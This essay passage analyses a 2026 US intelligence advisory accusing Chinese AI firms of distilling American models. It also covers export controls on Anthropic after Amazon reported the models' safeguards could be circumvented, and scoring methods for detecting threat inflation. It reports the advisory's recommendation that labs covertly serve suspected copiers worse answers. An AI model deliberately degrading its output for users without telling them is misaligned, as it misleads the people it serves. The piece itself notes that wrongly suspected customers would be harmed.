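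Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 early in 2025, but it continued to update V3, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date. Their list for Moonshot also includes a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Staff at the labs could have spotted these problems at once, so either they did not see the final text or nobody checked it carefully.

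The agencies also claimed that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' development, which they inferred from its scale and sophistication. This goes much further than claiming that distillation took place, and volume alone can't establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. The small share doesn't refute the claim, because a small amount of excellent data can make a big difference late in training. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Researchers could learn more by training two copies of a small model, one with distilled data and one without.

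The labs stood to gain from the stronger claim that Chinese companies depend on copying. It makes those companies' low prices seem to result from theft, and gives customers and governments a reason to avoid them. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million had embarrassed American companies that were spending far more, and the agencies called that figure misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The advisory also recommended that labs share more information with one another, which they might otherwise hesitate to do as competitors. But a company that has been robbed also gains from reporting it, so these benefits don't show that the accusation is false.

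China's foreign ministry called the claims in the US distillation advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which fits the evidence better than a complete denial.

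Outside commentators mostly questioned how the agencies had framed the accusation and what they proposed to do about it. Hsiao (2026) had pointed out in July, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that American developers also build products on Chinese models, though the Chinese companies had released those models for others to use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted that authors and artists are suing American labs for training on their work without permission. This may make the labs' complaint look hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the complaint is true.

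The Next Web was concerned about the agencies' advice that labs secretly give suspected copiers slightly worse answers, because an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would be harmed without any way of finding out. It also praised the agencies' caution in writing that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, without claiming that it had directed them. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55% to 80%. The agencies were therefore more careful about the government's role than about how much distillation mattered, although the claim about distillation was more useful to the labs.

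### Export controls on Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic's experience is evidence against the idea that ties to former officials get a company lenient treatment. By mid-2026, it had hired national security officials from the Biden administration, set up its advisory council and put one of President Trump's former deputy chiefs of staff on its board. On June 12, the government still imposed export controls that led the company to take its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for everyone.

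The day before, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to stay quiet, though it also sells its own AI models. An administration official said Anthropic had known this could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

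The White House and Anthropic were already on bad terms. The White House said it had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to the company said Anthropic had withdrawn that access without being threatened. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's findings thought that other models had similar abilities and that the government had overreacted.

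The episode shows that hiring many former officials does not guarantee lenient treatment, but it is weaker evidence that such hires don't help. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks, and Anthropic might have waited longer without the former officials' contacts. The company may also have hired so many of them because it expected trouble, in which case a simple comparison would make the hires look useless or even harmful.

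The former officials' contacts probably mattered too. In Emery and Faccio's contract data, only officials who had recently left an agency brought firms more business. Most of Anthropic's recruits had served under the previous president, which may have been a disadvantage with an administration that distrusted its predecessor. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the June decision involved the commerce secretary, who signed the letter imposing the controls, and Bessent, whose department had no formal responsibility for testing AI. One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to speak different languages.

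A fairer test would compare how the government responded to similar security reports about several labs. For each report, a researcher would need to know how serious the weakness was, how quickly the government acted, and which officials had ties to the company. If OpenAI or Google had models with the same weakness and faced no controls, that would suggest the government was harsher on Anthropic. It still wouldn't show whether the cause was Anthropic's hires, its dispute with the Pentagon, or its models' greater abilities.

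The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, and according to Axios, CAISI's head held technical meetings the following week. This left little time before the decision to check whether Amazon's method worked on competing models, which was the main point in dispute, though acting before checking would have been sensible if hackers were about to exploit a serious weakness. Someone with recent experience inside Anthropic could have helped officials check faster, but the government had removed Collin Burns, who had that experience, from CAISI two months earlier.

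### Early warning or threat inflation

A lab and an agency can together notice a danger that neither would see alone. The lab may see a hundred accounts asking oddly similar questions without knowing who owns them, while the agency may know that a foreign spy service uses the payment cards linked to those accounts. Former colleagues who now work on opposite sides can connect these facts in an afternoon, but their friendship can also make them less likely to challenge each other's doubtful claims.

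Counting false alarms won't show which of these has happened, because a sensible warning system produces many of them. Suppose that blocking the accounts would cost $2 million in lost business, while leaving them alone would cost $40 million if they belonged to spies. Blocking them is worthwhile whenever

probability of spying × $40 million > $2 million

or whenever the probability is above 5%. At just above that level, the lab would be right to act even though about 19 such alarms in 20 would be false.

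According to Garthoff, Cold War analysts reasoned similarly. They thought that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. But they built this caution into their estimates, so readers couldn't tell what the analysts thought was likely from what they thought it prudent to prepare for. They also overlooked that an American buildup might provoke a Soviet one. In the example above, an honest assessor would tell the lab that the probability was 6% and recommend blocking the accounts, whereas an assessor who inflated the threat would put it at 60%.

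To detect inflation, researchers need those probabilities in writing, with dates, so that they can compare them with what later evidence shows. One common measure is the Brier score:

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and a lower score is better. Suppose that assessors with ties to a lab give a 60% probability to each of 50 accusations against its foreign rivals, assessors without ties give 35%, and 15 of the accusations prove true. The first group would score 0.30 and the second about 0.21. If 30 proved true instead, the first group would have the better score, and its higher estimates would look like expertise. The claims should concern present facts, such as who owns an account, because a warning can prevent a future attack but can't change who owned the account when the assessor wrote the estimate.

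Partners also need to record where each piece of evidence came from. If a lab tells an agency about a suspicious campaign, the agency publishes a warning, and the lab then cites the warning as confirmation, readers may think they have two sources when they have one. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% probability, and a report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to about 43%. A second, independent report raises it to about 69%, but repeating the first should leave it at about 43%. The labs' public accusations preceded both the White House memo and the September advisory, so readers need to know how much of the agencies' evidence was new.

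It would also help to compare a lab's accuracy on claims that help it with its accuracy on claims that hurt it. In 2026 Anthropic warned about Chinese companies copying its models and played down Amazon's findings about Anthropic's safeguards. Both positions suited the company, and both may have been right. If a lab often exaggerated the risks from competitors and understated the risks from its own products, officials should discount both kinds of claim. If it was equally accurate about competitors and itself, they could rely on it more, even when it had something to gain.

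Secrecy makes such records harder to use but doesn't prevent agencies from keeping them. An agency's inspector general could keep the original estimates, any dissents, the list of sources and a record of the assessors' ties. A few years later, people with no part in the partnership could score the claims for the inspector. The inspector could then publish average scores for assessors with and without ties to a lab, without revealing what any individual claim was about.
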